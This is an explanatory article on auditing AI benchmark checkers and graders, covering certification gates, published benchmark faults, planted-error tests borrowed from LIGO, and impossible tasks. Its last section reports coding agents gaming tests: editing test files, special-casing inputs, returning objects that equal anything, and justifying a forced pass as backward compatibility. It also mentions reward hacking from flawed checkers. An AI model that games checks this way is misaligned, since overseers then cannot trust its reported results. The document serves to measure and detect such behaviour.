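Where possible, it is better to create new inputs with known answers. In another task, the agent writes a program that uses ultrasonic signals to locate damage in a plate. The task comes with a placeholder program that always gives the centre of the plate. One checker tested only whether the answers were valid coordinates, so it passed the placeholder. Veritas's checker used planted cases to test the program. It altered the signals to imitate damage at three chosen points and required the program to locate each within 3 centimetres. The placeholder failed and the reference solution passed.

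Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven general-purpose coding agents, all running the same model. Veritas's checkers agreed most closely with the official verdicts on all four benchmarks that use a program to score agents' work. On τ²-bench, its kappa was 0.79, against 0.73 for the runner-up, but two runs of the runner-up differed by 0.08, so that lead could be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Veritas's checkers rejected 89% of the solutions that the researchers had made wrong by cutting them short or corrupting them, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

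The problem of common authorship also arises here if the same model writes the checker and later attempts the task.

### Certifying a checker on a refund task

Reading a checker's code is a poor way to find out whether its verdicts are right. It is better to run it on attempts whose correctness is already known, which Zhang and colleagues call candidates. They put official checkers through five tests, or gates:

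1. The checker passes the reference solution.
2. It passes some candidates and fails others.
3. Removing any one of its checks changes the verdict on at least one candidate.
4. A person examines every unexpected verdict and decides whether the checker or the candidate is at fault.
5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

Suppose a customer has sent back a $40 kettle and wants a refund. The agent should ask her to confirm, mark the order as returned, and then refund $40 to her card. The checker makes three checks:

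- The database lists the order as returned.
- The database contains a $40 refund to the right card.
- The customer agreed before the refund.

The database has no field for the last check, so the check has to search the transcript for the customer's message, which the agent didn't write.

The evaluator starts with three candidates. The first is the full run, which serves as the reference solution. The second leaves out the last database change, the refund, but keeps the conversation, so the agent still tells the customer that her money is on its way. The third is an empty run, in which the agent does nothing.

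The checker has to pass the full run and fail the other two candidates. If it fails the full run, perhaps because the database stores the amount as 4,000 cents, the evaluator fixes the checker before going on. A checker that relied on the agent's closing message would wrongly pass the run without the refund.

The evaluator then removes the checks one at a time:

| Candidate | All three checks | Without the "returned" check | Without the "refund" check | Without the "agreed" check |
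|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Run without its last change | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Empty run | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Removing the refund check changes a verdict, but removing either of the other two checks changes nothing, so the three candidates would not reveal a mistake that made one of those two always pass. The evaluator needs two more candidates: a run that refunds the money but never marks the order as returned, and a run that refunds the money before the customer agrees. A $45 refund would also be useful for testing whether the checker compares the amount or accepts any refund.

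Suppose another candidate refunds the $40 in two payments of $20, and the checker fails it. The checker is too strict if the shop allows split payments; otherwise, the candidate is wrong. Someone has to decide which is true, and the evaluator may not drop the case just because it is awkward.

When a checker passes a candidate that was meant to fail, the candidate is often correct. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues made 133 candidates by cutting short or corrupting the reference solutions, and 44 of them passed the official tests. Of those 44, 34 met every requirement of the task, including 15 in which the alteration had no real effect. The other 10 violated a requirement that the tests didn't check.

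Repeated runs catch verdicts that depend on timing or chance. The refund checker will always give the same result on the same records, but software tests sometimes don't. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, and an agent's fix has to pass tests taken from the original project. Zhang and colleagues put 140 tasks through the gates and excluded two because the verdicts changed between runs.

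The other 138 passed all five gates, but the candidates were only the reference fix, an empty fix and, for most tasks, the reference fix with one line missing. None was a correct fix written differently, so the gates couldn't detect tests that reject such fixes. The τ²-bench candidates did include correct alternatives, such as a run with a harmless extra look-up, and no task rejected them. Evaluators should include at least one correct solution by someone who hasn't seen the reference, because a checker's author may not notice which details are optional.

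### How often published checkers fail

Zhang and colleagues found faults in the official scoring of all six benchmarks they audited, five of which use checkers. For every fault in the table, they ran a candidate against the real checker and got the wrong verdict.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Tasks examined | Tasks with confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Mixed technical work | 82 | 27 pass a wrong candidate or fail a correct one |
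| τ²-bench | Customer service | 146 | 33 pass a near miss, and in 24 more an empty run passes the database comparison |
| DeepSWE | Programming | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference fix with one piece missing |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 33 | 6 pass a defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | Scientific computing | 39 | 3 pass a defective output |

The researchers' table lists 66 and 70 tasks for the last two benchmarks, but they could test only 33 and 39 because the rest did not work properly on their machines. The grader for the sixth benchmark, MCP-Atlas, changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks.

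Most of the faults cause checkers to accept wrong work. One checker in Agents' Last Exam compares five totals from a customer database but does not check which customer made each transaction, so it gives full marks to a solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". In the 24 τ²-bench tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing leaves the same records as one that deals with the customer properly. In 23 of these tasks, the benchmark checks only the records.

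The more common complaint about SWE-bench is that its tests reject correct work. Before releasing the Verified set in 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% for various reasons and drew the 500 Verified tasks from the rest. Even so, in *UTBoost* (2025), Yu and colleagues found that 26 of the 500 had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

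OpenAI audited the set again in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI picked problems where faults were likely, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 are 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, 362 of which the audit didn't cover. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, were also faulty. OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks, so outside confirmation would be valuable.

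A simple answer key can also be wrong. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems with stored answers. In June 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The revised hardest tier has 43 problems, compared with 50 originally. When a stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem fails, and one that repeats the problem author's mistake passes.

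Sometimes a task's checker and instructions each look fine separately but contradict each other. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, built BenchGuard, which uses language models to compare a task's instructions, reference solution, checker and software set-up. They found 12 defects in the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. In one task, the instructions require a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the checker searches for the drugs' names, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

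BenchGuard was also tested on 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench that experts had already reviewed. The experts' corrections covered 24 issues. Five language models together found 20 of these, and the best single model found 13. All five also found a problem the experts had missed, which was that one reference solution drops two samples although the instructions don't mention this.

The audit cost less than $15, but the models reported 383 findings that people had to sort through. A language model's report of a fault needs confirmation, preferably by running a candidate. In the audit of Agents' Last Exam, an AI auditor reported 723 suspected faults, and 158 of them survived a second model's attempt to refute them. The researchers tested 70 by running candidates and confirmed 36. Another 31 tests were inconclusive, so the true number of faulty tasks may be higher than 27.

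Agents that operate websites and desktop software are harder to check, because they can complete a task in many ways. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 runs (10.7%) the agent had done the task correctly, and in 7 (4.7%) the task was broken.

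| Benchmark | Failures examined | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

One broken task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. This was a mistake, although evaluators sometimes set impossible tasks on purpose to see what a model does. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where some ran into a broken search engine or a test designed to keep bots out. WorkArena checks the records and fields that the agent should have changed in a business database. The audit found no WorkArena runs wrongly marked as failures, but 24 runs are too few to rule such errors out.

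The audit also depends on judgment. Two language models reviewed all 150 runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the reviewer. Without screenshots, one model recognised 8 correct runs instead of 14, and the other recognised 6 instead of 10.

Bellibatlu and colleagues examined 34 tools in four tool-use benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. They chose some of the tools because they already knew of problems, so the count doesn't estimate how common defects are. They then examined all 25 tools that change the simulated environment in AgentDojo, a security benchmark. At least 5 of them don't work as documented. One books a rental car without storing the end time, but includes it in the confirmation message.

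### How each error moves a leaderboard

Let *p* be the share of tasks that a model solves correctly. Let *r* be the share of correct solutions that the checker rejects, and *a* the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Then:

reported score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

The table gives the reported scores of four models under three checkers.

| Checker | Solves 100% | Solves 80% | Solves 60% | Solves 0% |
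|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Rejects a fifth of correct work | 80% | 64% | 48% | 0% |
| Accepts a fifth of wrong work | 100% | 84% | 68% | 20% |

Rejecting correct work lowers the highest possible score, and accepting wrong work raises the lowest. Both errors narrow the gaps between models. In the table, either error shrinks the 20-point gap between the two middle models to 16 points. If every model faces the same error rates, any gap is multiplied by 1 − *r* − *a*, so the models stay in the same order as long as the two rates add up to less than 1.

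A checker's errors can change the ranking of models when they affect some models more than others. Suppose one model solves 80% of the problems and another solves 60%. An overly strict checker penalises a model that solves problems in unusual ways. If it rejects 30% of the stronger model's correct work but only 5% of the weaker model's, they score 56% and 57%, and the weaker model leads. A lenient checker helps a model whose failures look nearly right. If it accepts 60% of the weaker model's failures and none of the stronger model's, the weaker model scores 84% to the stronger model's 80%. Tu and colleagues report that corrections to ScienceAgentBench raised the scores of some model set-ups and lowered others.

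Rejecting correct work matters more as models improve. Suppose the checkers for 5 tasks in 100 reject every solution. A model that could solve half the tasks loses two or three points, which hardly matters next to its 50 real failures. A model that could solve every task scores 95%, and all of its recorded failures are checker errors. The hardest problems on a benchmark may then seem hard only because their tests are wrong, which is why OpenAI looked for faults among the problems that models often failed.

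If a test requires a detail that the task description never mentions, a model may pass because it saw the reference solution in training rather than because it is better than other models. OpenAI's February audit found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems.

A checker that accepts wrong work does more damage when developers use it to train a model, because training then rewards the wrong work it accepts. Zhang and colleagues note that a self-improving system with a flawed checker ends up optimising for the flaw instead of the task, a failure known as reward hacking.

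A checker can reject correct work or accept wrong work, so an auditor has to examine both the failures and the passes. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their corrections could only raise the agents' scores. An audit of the passes might lower them again.

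## Planting known errors to test a grader

Evaluators can test a grader in the same way as a checker, by giving it work whose errors are already known. Natural errors are hard to use because someone has to find them first, and nobody knows how many that person missed. Evaluators can get around this by planting errors themselves. Physicists who search for gravitational waves have planted signals in their own detectors since at least 2002, and their methods carry over well to AI evaluation.

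### Three kinds of injection at LIGO

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-wave Observatory (LIGO) has detectors in Washington state and Louisiana. Each uses laser light to compare the lengths of two long arms with mirrors at their ends. A passing gravitational wave, for example from two colliding black holes, changes one length relative to the other by a tiny amount, and a program searches the noisy record for that change. In 2002 nobody had detected a wave, so the physicists had no real examples to test the search on.

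A software injection adds a simulated signal to data that the detector has already recorded. This takes little enough effort that physicists can do it thousands of times. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2010) used injections spaced 100 seconds apart on average. The physicists varied the strength of the signals and plotted the share that the search found at each strength, which shows how faint a wave it can detect. But a software injection tests only the analysis. If the physicists are wrong about how the detector responds to a wave, the simulated signal contains the same mistake and the search may find it anyway.

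A hardware injection tests the detector as well. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how varying the power of an extra laser aimed at one of the mirrors moves the mirror much as a gravitational wave would. The signal then has to pass through the detector's controls and electronics before the search can find it. *Testing the LIGO Inspiral Analysis with Hardware Injections* (Brown) reports that in one such test, after LIGO's first scientific run, the search found all four signals and timed them to within 1/4096 of a second. Its distance estimates were right to within about 30%, the known uncertainty of the calibration.

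Hardware injections can also expose a fault that software injections can't. LIGO discards a candidate signal if other sensors registered a disturbance at the same moment. If one of those sensors also reacts to gravitational waves, LIGO discards real signals. A software injection doesn't affect those sensors, so it can't reveal this fault.

Injecting signals into the detector throughout a run isn't practical, so there are too few hardware injections to measure a detection rate. The physicists use them to confirm that software injections are realistic, then take their statistics from the software injections. Hardware injections can't reproduce some neutron star mergers, because the laser can't move the mirror far enough at high frequencies. During one run, the injection system at the Washington detector also cut out at random times, which put abrupt jumps into the signal.

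A blind injection is a hardware injection that only a small team knows about. In the search by Abadie and colleagues, a blind injection passed every test, and the physicists, who did not know it had been planted, investigated it as a possible first detection. They calculated that noise alone would produce an event like it once in 43 years. Their searches together amounted to 5.1 years of data, so the chance of at least one such false alarm was about 10%. They considered that too high, and neither confirmed the event nor ruled it out.

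This tested the physicists' judgment while they thought the signal might be real, which an announced rehearsal can't do. But it was the only injection of its type in the exercise, and one case isn't enough to estimate how often such judgments are right. Advanced LIGO, the upgraded detector, had no blind injections in its first run, and Biwer and colleagues say none are planned.

### The same three tests in an AI evaluation

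| At LIGO | In an AI evaluation | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software injection | Edit a stored transcript and grade it | The grader | Whether the pipeline gives the grader the right evidence |
| Hardware injection | Run a scripted agent that makes a known mistake | Recording, grading and scoring together | What people do with the result |
| Blind injection | Run the same case without telling staff | The staff's review as well | How often they err, because such cases are few |

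Suppose an evaluator tests whether a grader notices when an airline's agent cancels a reservation against the rules. She inserts a forbidden cancellation into several hundred stored transcripts, and the grader may catch most of them. But if the live pipeline shortens long transcripts before grading, and cancellations tend to come near the end, the grader would miss many of them in service despite doing well on the edited transcripts. Running a scripted agent that makes a forbidden cancellation through the live pipeline would expose the fault, because its transcripts would be shortened in the same way.

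Hiding such a case from staff shows whether the person who receives the grader's warning investigates it or dismisses it. Staff should know that hidden cases occur, and someone has to remove them from the results afterwards, as LIGO does. (Evaluators also set traps for the agent itself, which raises different problems.)

Planted errors can also test the pipeline's record-keeping. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose information goes out of date during a task, such as when a clinic moves an appointment after the agent has read its location. The episode is a fair test only if the agent saw the old location before the change, so a program checks the archived record of every episode. To test this program, the researchers corrupted copies of the records, for instance by altering the time of the change. They ran several such challenges, and two gave very different results.

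| Who designed the corruptions | Caught | Accepted as clean | No verdict | Sound records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A GPT-6 chat that had seen only the rules and the record format | 24 of 26 | 0 | 2 | 0 of 10 |
| A Gemini agent that also had copies of records and wrote the code | 25 of 39 | 12 | 2 | 3 of 16 |

The researchers turned the chat's descriptions into corrupted records themselves in the GPT-6 challenge, but ran the agent's code without reading it in the Gemini challenge. They dispute 19 of the Gemini agent's expected verdicts but kept its labels in the published counts. The Gemini cases seem to have been harder for any method, since simple log checks caught 19 of the 26 GPT-6 corruptions and only 4 of the 39 Gemini ones.

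Neither set is a random sample of real faults, so neither gives the program's true error rate. But a developer who had run only the GPT-6 challenge would have concluded that the program never accepts a corrupted record. It is worth having someone outside the team both design and build the cases.

### A procedure for planting errors

1. List the types of error that matter, preferably from an audit of real failures.
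2. Start from items that someone has verified as clean.
3. Put one error into each item.
4. Keep the clean twin, which is the same item without the error.
5. Seal the answer key so that nobody can tune the grader to it.
6. Ask reviewers who haven't seen the key to confirm that the error is there and is the only one.
7. Run the grader on both versions, and report detection and false alarms together.

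A test item with one planted error is easier to interpret than an item with three, because a grader may flag the latter after detecting only one. A copy without the error shows how the grader responds to text of the same length, style and subject when nothing is wrong. If the grader flags both versions, it was probably responding to something other than the planted error.

The second and third steps are harder than they look. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found this with medical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Several companies sell AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Fox and colleagues examined whether a grader that reads the transcript and the note can tell when a fact is missing from the note.

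They first checked whether notes written by clinicians could serve as the clean items. All 98 notes differed from their transcripts in at least one material way, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note in the two collections. A grader that flagged one of these notes would usually have been right. The researchers therefore used language models to list the facts in each transcript and correct the notes to match. In a test on consultations the researchers had written themselves, the listing step recovered 646 of 650 known facts. After the corrections, 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest final check.

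Removing a fact was also difficult because medical notes may repeat a finding, such as under the examination and again in the doctor's conclusion. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 44% failed verification, mostly because the fact remained somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers discarded the failures. Language models did most of this verification. A physician on the team validated 70 items but was only partly blinded, so the benchmark falls short of the blind human review that the sixth step calls for.

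### Why detection needs a false-alarm rate

The finished benchmark has 298 notes with an omission and 202 with something added or altered. Fox and colleagues first measured how often a grader rated a flawed note below its error-free version, counting a tie as half, so that guessing gives 0.5. Across eight versions of an ordinary grader, results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

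In real use, the grader has no second version of a note to compare it with and must decide whether to flag the note on its own. The table gives the results for omissions on this harder test. The first two graders read the whole note and give an overall judgment. The other two list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one.

| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
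|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict, asked once | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Score from 0 to 10, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact list and checks in a single request | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Fact list and checks in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |

The yes-or-no grader detects the most omissions, but it also flags nearly a third of perfect notes. Asking a model whether anything is missing gives it nothing in the note to examine, while the list of facts gives it something to check. If a tenth of real notes had an omission and these rates held, the single request would raise 37 correct flags and 56 false ones per 1,000 notes, and the separate steps would raise 25 correct flags and 24 false ones. Which is better depends on whether a missed allergy or a wasted review does more harm.

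There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. First, the researchers settled the flagging rules for the two list-based methods after seeing results, although an earlier test of the separate steps on held-out notes gave a similar detection rate of 20.6%, with 2.1% false alarms. Second, the ordinary graders had to answer without reasoning first. When the researchers tried a Gemini model whose reasoning could not be switched off, one ordinary design detected 19–21% of omissions with 1–4% false alarms, so the ordinary graders' failure partly reflects the test conditions.

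Testing a change to a grader's instructions also requires measuring both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. On a separate set of texts labelled by physicians, the researchers tested adding a clause about completeness to the instructions. Detection rose from 88% to 97%, but false alarms rose from 53% to 73%. At the same false-alarm rate, the two versions had identical detection rates, so the new wording had made the grader more likely to flag any text.

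A grader's detection rate is its sensitivity, and its false-alarm rate is 1 minus its specificity. An evaluator who trusts both figures can use them to adjust the grader's score on a larger set of outputs.

### Planting errors of different sizes

LIGO's physicists learn how faint a signal they can find by planting signals of many strengths. Gatti Pinheiro does something similar with factual answers in *Can We Trust the Judges?* His program writes five versions of the correct answer to each of 100 questions. One is a faithful paraphrase, and the others contain progressively more mistakes, up to a version with 80% of the facts changed. A good grader's scores should fall steadily across the five.

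He measured this with a rank correlation, where a perfect ordering scores 1. Models that rated an answer directly scored between 0.70 and 0.86, while methods that split the answer into claims and checked each one scored between 0.94 and 0.96. Most of the models differed between the two groups, so the fairest comparison available is Llama 3.3 70B, the only one tried both ways. It scored 0.86 when rating directly and 0.94 when checking claims.

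The test also favored the claim-checking methods, because they measure the share of claims that are correct and the test varied the share of facts changed. Gatti Pinheiro developed one of these methods himself. He notes that some edits left the meaning intact and others created contradictions, so the steps between versions are uneven.

Planted effects can test statistical methods as well as language models. Some audits look for combinations of identities that a model treats differently from what each identity alone would predict. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal et al., 2026) tested the usual method for finding them on language models' answers to personality questionnaires about 10,000 invented people. Nobody knows which combinations get special treatment in the real answers, so the researchers kept the average effect of each identity and randomly reversed the sign of the remainder in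 each person's answers. This cancels any special effect of a combination but keeps the noise realistic. They could then add effects of known size to chosen combinations, or add none.

When no errors were planted, every flag was a false alarm. The usual method flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 combinations in each dataset. It flags a combination that lies further from the average than either identity does alone, but two separate effects can add up to that. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. Muslim women are then 5 points from the average by Pythagoras's theorem, although the combination has no effect of its own. The proposed method compares each combination with the sum of the separate effects, and it flagged an average of 0.09 combinations per dataset.

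The researchers' method found 84% of the planted effects, while the usual method found 32% after the researchers corrected its significance test to prevent most of the false alarms. The result depended on the direction of the planted effect. When a small effect pushed answers further in the direction the two identities already pushed them, the usual method found 43% and the new one found 38%. When the effect was at a right angle to that direction, the usual method found none and the new one found 53%. An evaluator who had planted only effects of the first kind would have preferred the usual method.

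Planting can also create unintended errors. When the researchers rounded the answers to whole points on a questionnaire scale, about three combinations per dataset departed from simple addition even though they had planted nothing. Their own method then flagged at least one combination in 20% of the datasets.

### Planted errors may be too easy

An editor who plants misspellings learns how well a proofreader finds misspellings, but may not learn how well the proofreader finds wrong dates. If the planted errors are more conspicuous than natural ones, the grader's measured detection rate will be higher than its rate on natural errors.

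Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted 450 errors in 150 academic papers. They gave each paper a misspelling, a claim with its meaning reversed, and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the 180 errors in 60 of the papers.

| Papers given at once | Errors planted | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
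| 1 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 3 or 7 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the runs with up to seven papers, the model found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 misspellings and 6 of 12 reversed claims. These samples are too small to be conclusive, and "dolphin choir" accounted for 37 of the 60 absurd phrases in the scored papers. Still, the results suggest that a test with only obvious errors could overstate how well a grader finds subtler ones.

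The collapse with eight papers is harder to interpret. The model found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven, so one more paper is unlikely to have overloaded it. It had to fetch each paper from a web address, and the fetching may have failed. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations. In either case, the model reported no problem and returned well-formatted findings about phrases such as "telepathic squirrel", which appear in none of the papers. A pipeline should run an ordinary text search for every quoted error and reject any that isn't in the document.

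Parekh and colleagues cite SPOT, a 2025 benchmark of 83 published papers containing natural errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. No model tested found more than 21.1% of the errors. In another study they cite, experts planted inconsistencies in technical documents, and the best model found 64%. The studies used different documents and models, so we can't attribute the whole gap to planting.

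In the clinical notes, the best ordinary grader scored 0.69 at telling a flawed note from the clean version when every mention of the deleted fact had been removed. When the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the score was 0.53, close to guessing. Real notes often repeat important facts, so a benchmark built only from complete removals would make the grader look better than it is.

Fox and colleagues also ran their methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, and none of the flagging thresholds set on the benchmark carried over. After they recalibrated the single-request method, it still detected more omissions than the best ordinary grader, with half as many false alarms. Results on the planted errors predicted which method was better here, but not how well it would perform in use.

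To make planted errors more realistic, evaluators can take the mixture of error types from audits of real failures, vary the wording, and include errors that leave some trace. They can also compare the planted errors with human-made ones. Gatti Pinheiro did this on 20 questions, showing evaluators his program's altered answers beside an expert's without saying which was which. The evaluators found no meaningful difference in 85% of the comparisons. This suggests that the program's errors are similar to an expert's, but the expert also planted errors deliberately, so the test doesn't show that either set resembles errors that occur naturally.

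The most direct remedy is to collect a smaller set of natural errors, run the same grader on the natural and planted errors, and publish the difference in its performance. LIGO similarly uses a few hardware injections to validate many software ones. But the natural set is also biased, because people tend to find the more noticeable errors.

### The label may answer a different question

A grader can be marked wrong even when its judgment is correct. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, studied systems that answer questions from supplied passages. They altered one fact in the passages, such as changing a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%. Three models answered questions from the altered passages, and the same three models then graded every answer against the original passages. The main analysis used the 275 of 300 questions whose altered passages passed five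 checks, including that the passages agreed with one another and no longer revealed the original fact.

The answer key recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted claim, but the graders had to flag any factual error. If an answer avoided the planted claim but was wrong about something else, a correct flag counted as a false alarm. For example, one answer attributed a change in accounting rules to the American securities regulator, but the passages credited a different body. The grader flagged this error, and the flag was counted as a false alarm.

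A person reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that 22 were other real errors, two were mistakes in the key, and one was unclear. None was clearly a false alarm, but the true share of false alarms could be above zero, because Selvam and Ghosh chose the cases to cover different kinds of answer and only one person judged them. Without the review, the graders would have seemed much less precise than they were.

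The key also has to describe the answer, not just the altered passage. Only 437 of the 897 answers (49%) simply adopted the planted claim. In the rest, the model gave the original fact, gave both versions, refused, or wrote about something else. If the key had treated every answer to an altered passage as wrong, graders would have been marked down for missing errors that the answers didn't contain.

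The solution is to ask the grader a question whose answer is in the key, or to have a person check every flag that doesn't match a planted error. Parekh and colleagues didn't do this. In one paper, their model reported six problems, none of them planted, and nobody checked whether they were real.

### Records that are too thin

Sometimes nobody can calculate a detection rate from the stored data, and the software calculates one anyway. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Four Ledgers, Not One Score*, examined a private project that had planted 69 errors in 47 synthetic Japanese care notes. Reviewers had finished 22 of the notes. They confirmed 22 planted errors, rejected 9, and added 79 problems of their own. The project's scoring program would turn these counts into a precision of 0.710 and a recall of 0.218. (Precision is the share of a grader's flags that are correct, and recall is another name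 for sensitivity.)

The records contained no grader's output for these notes, and the program calculated both scores from a list of the planted errors where a list of the grader's findings should have been. The scores would therefore be the same however well a grader performed. The score of 0.710 is the share of reviewed planted errors that people accepted as errors (22 of 31), and 0.218 is the share of problems on the final list that were accepted planted errors (22 of 101).

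Chang and Zhu recommend keeping four separate records:

| Record | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Plants | Each planted error, with the text before and after the change |
| Detections | The grader's raw output, including empty output, with the versions of the model and instructions |
| Human decisions | Whether a reviewer confirmed, rejected or was unsure about each detection |
| Human discoveries | Problems that people found for themselves |

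They would allow a precision or recall figure only if the grader's output is on file, the grader couldn't see the answer key, and people have judged every detection that counts towards the score. People must also have searched for missed errors by a documented method. The test items must be separate from those used to tune the grader, and the rule for matching detections to errors must be on record. If any condition fails, the rate is unknown. The project's program instead returned 1.0 whenever the denominator was zero, so a grader that reported nothing could have received full marks for precision.

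Of the 31 planted errors they checked, the reviewers rejected nine (29%) as not being errors, which makes those nine poor tests of a grader. A grader that agreed with the reviewers in every case would have found only the other 22, and its measured sensitivity would have been 71%.

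## Planting impossible tasks and marker strings to test a model

Evaluators can also plant cases to test the model itself. A coding agent that passes every test gets the same score whether it solved the problem or found a way around the tests. Evaluators can detect such workarounds by setting a task that no correct solution can pass, since an agent that passes it must have got around the tests. They can also check whether a model has memorised part of its training data by planting a random string in the data and later testing whether the model can reproduce it.

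### A task that no correct solution can pass

Suppose an agent has to write a function *f* that doubles a number, and a test requires `f(2) == 4`. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes tasks like this impossible in two ways. The one-off version changes the expected value from 4 to 5. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it.

| Version | Tests | Correct function | How an agent could still pass |
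|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `f(2) == 4` | Passes | Write the correct function |
| One-off | `f(2) == 5` | Fails | Return 5 whenever the input is 2, or edit the test |
| Conflicting | `f(2) == 4` and `f(2) == 5` | Fails | Return 4 on the first call and 5 on the second, or edit a test |

An agent can pass an impossible version of a task only by violating the specification, so an ordinary checker can detect cheating without anyone judging the agent's motives. The cheating rate is the share of impossible tasks that the agent passes, ideally 0%. The original task is the clean twin, which shows whether the agent can do the work when the tests are sound.

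A pass shows what the agent did but not why. In one task, the agent had to stop Django, a web framework, from using two outdated setting names. The altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave it priority and called this backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this explanation was an excuse or a misunderstanding, and no outside measurement of intent could settle it.

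The instructions also affect what a pass means. An agent told to follow the specification and pass all the tests can pass only by breaking the first instruction to obey the second. In their main experiments, Zhong and colleagues therefore told agents to stop if they found a flawed test and not to write code to get around it, so an agent that passed had disobeyed a direct instruction.

### What the 2025 experiments found

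Zhong and colleagues altered 103 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and about 350 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agents could read and edit the tests, and had several attempts with feedback. GPT-5, the most capable model in the experiment, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, including returning an object that counts as equal to anything.

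Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The effects of the set-up are more useful to an evaluator today:

| Change to the set-up | Tasks | Model | Cheating rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
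| The same option | Conflicting SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions instead of one | Conflicting SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the agents then did worse on the original tasks. A low cheating rate therefore doesn't prove that a model won't cheat elsewhere. An evaluator who had tried only the strict instructions would have measured a 1% cheating rate for GPT-5 and might have called it trustworthy.

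Every pass on an impossible task is a known case of cheating, so evaluators can also use the transcripts to test graders. Two Claude models from 2025 caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, where a solution can involve many files, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%.

### Newer models, and two ways to catch them

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. The paper is a single-author preprint from a small company, Cygnux Labs, and nobody appears to have repeated the work yet.

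| Model | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed | Overall cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 21.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 2.8% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 1.7% |

Every agent that cheated did so by adding a special case to its code to pass the altered test. One special case can't satisfy two contradictory tests, so passing a conflicting task would have required a more elaborate trick. Sonnet's overall rate of 21.7% averages 43% on one version and zero on the other, so it depends on the mix of tasks. The rates also aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, partly because these agents had three submissions instead of up to ten.

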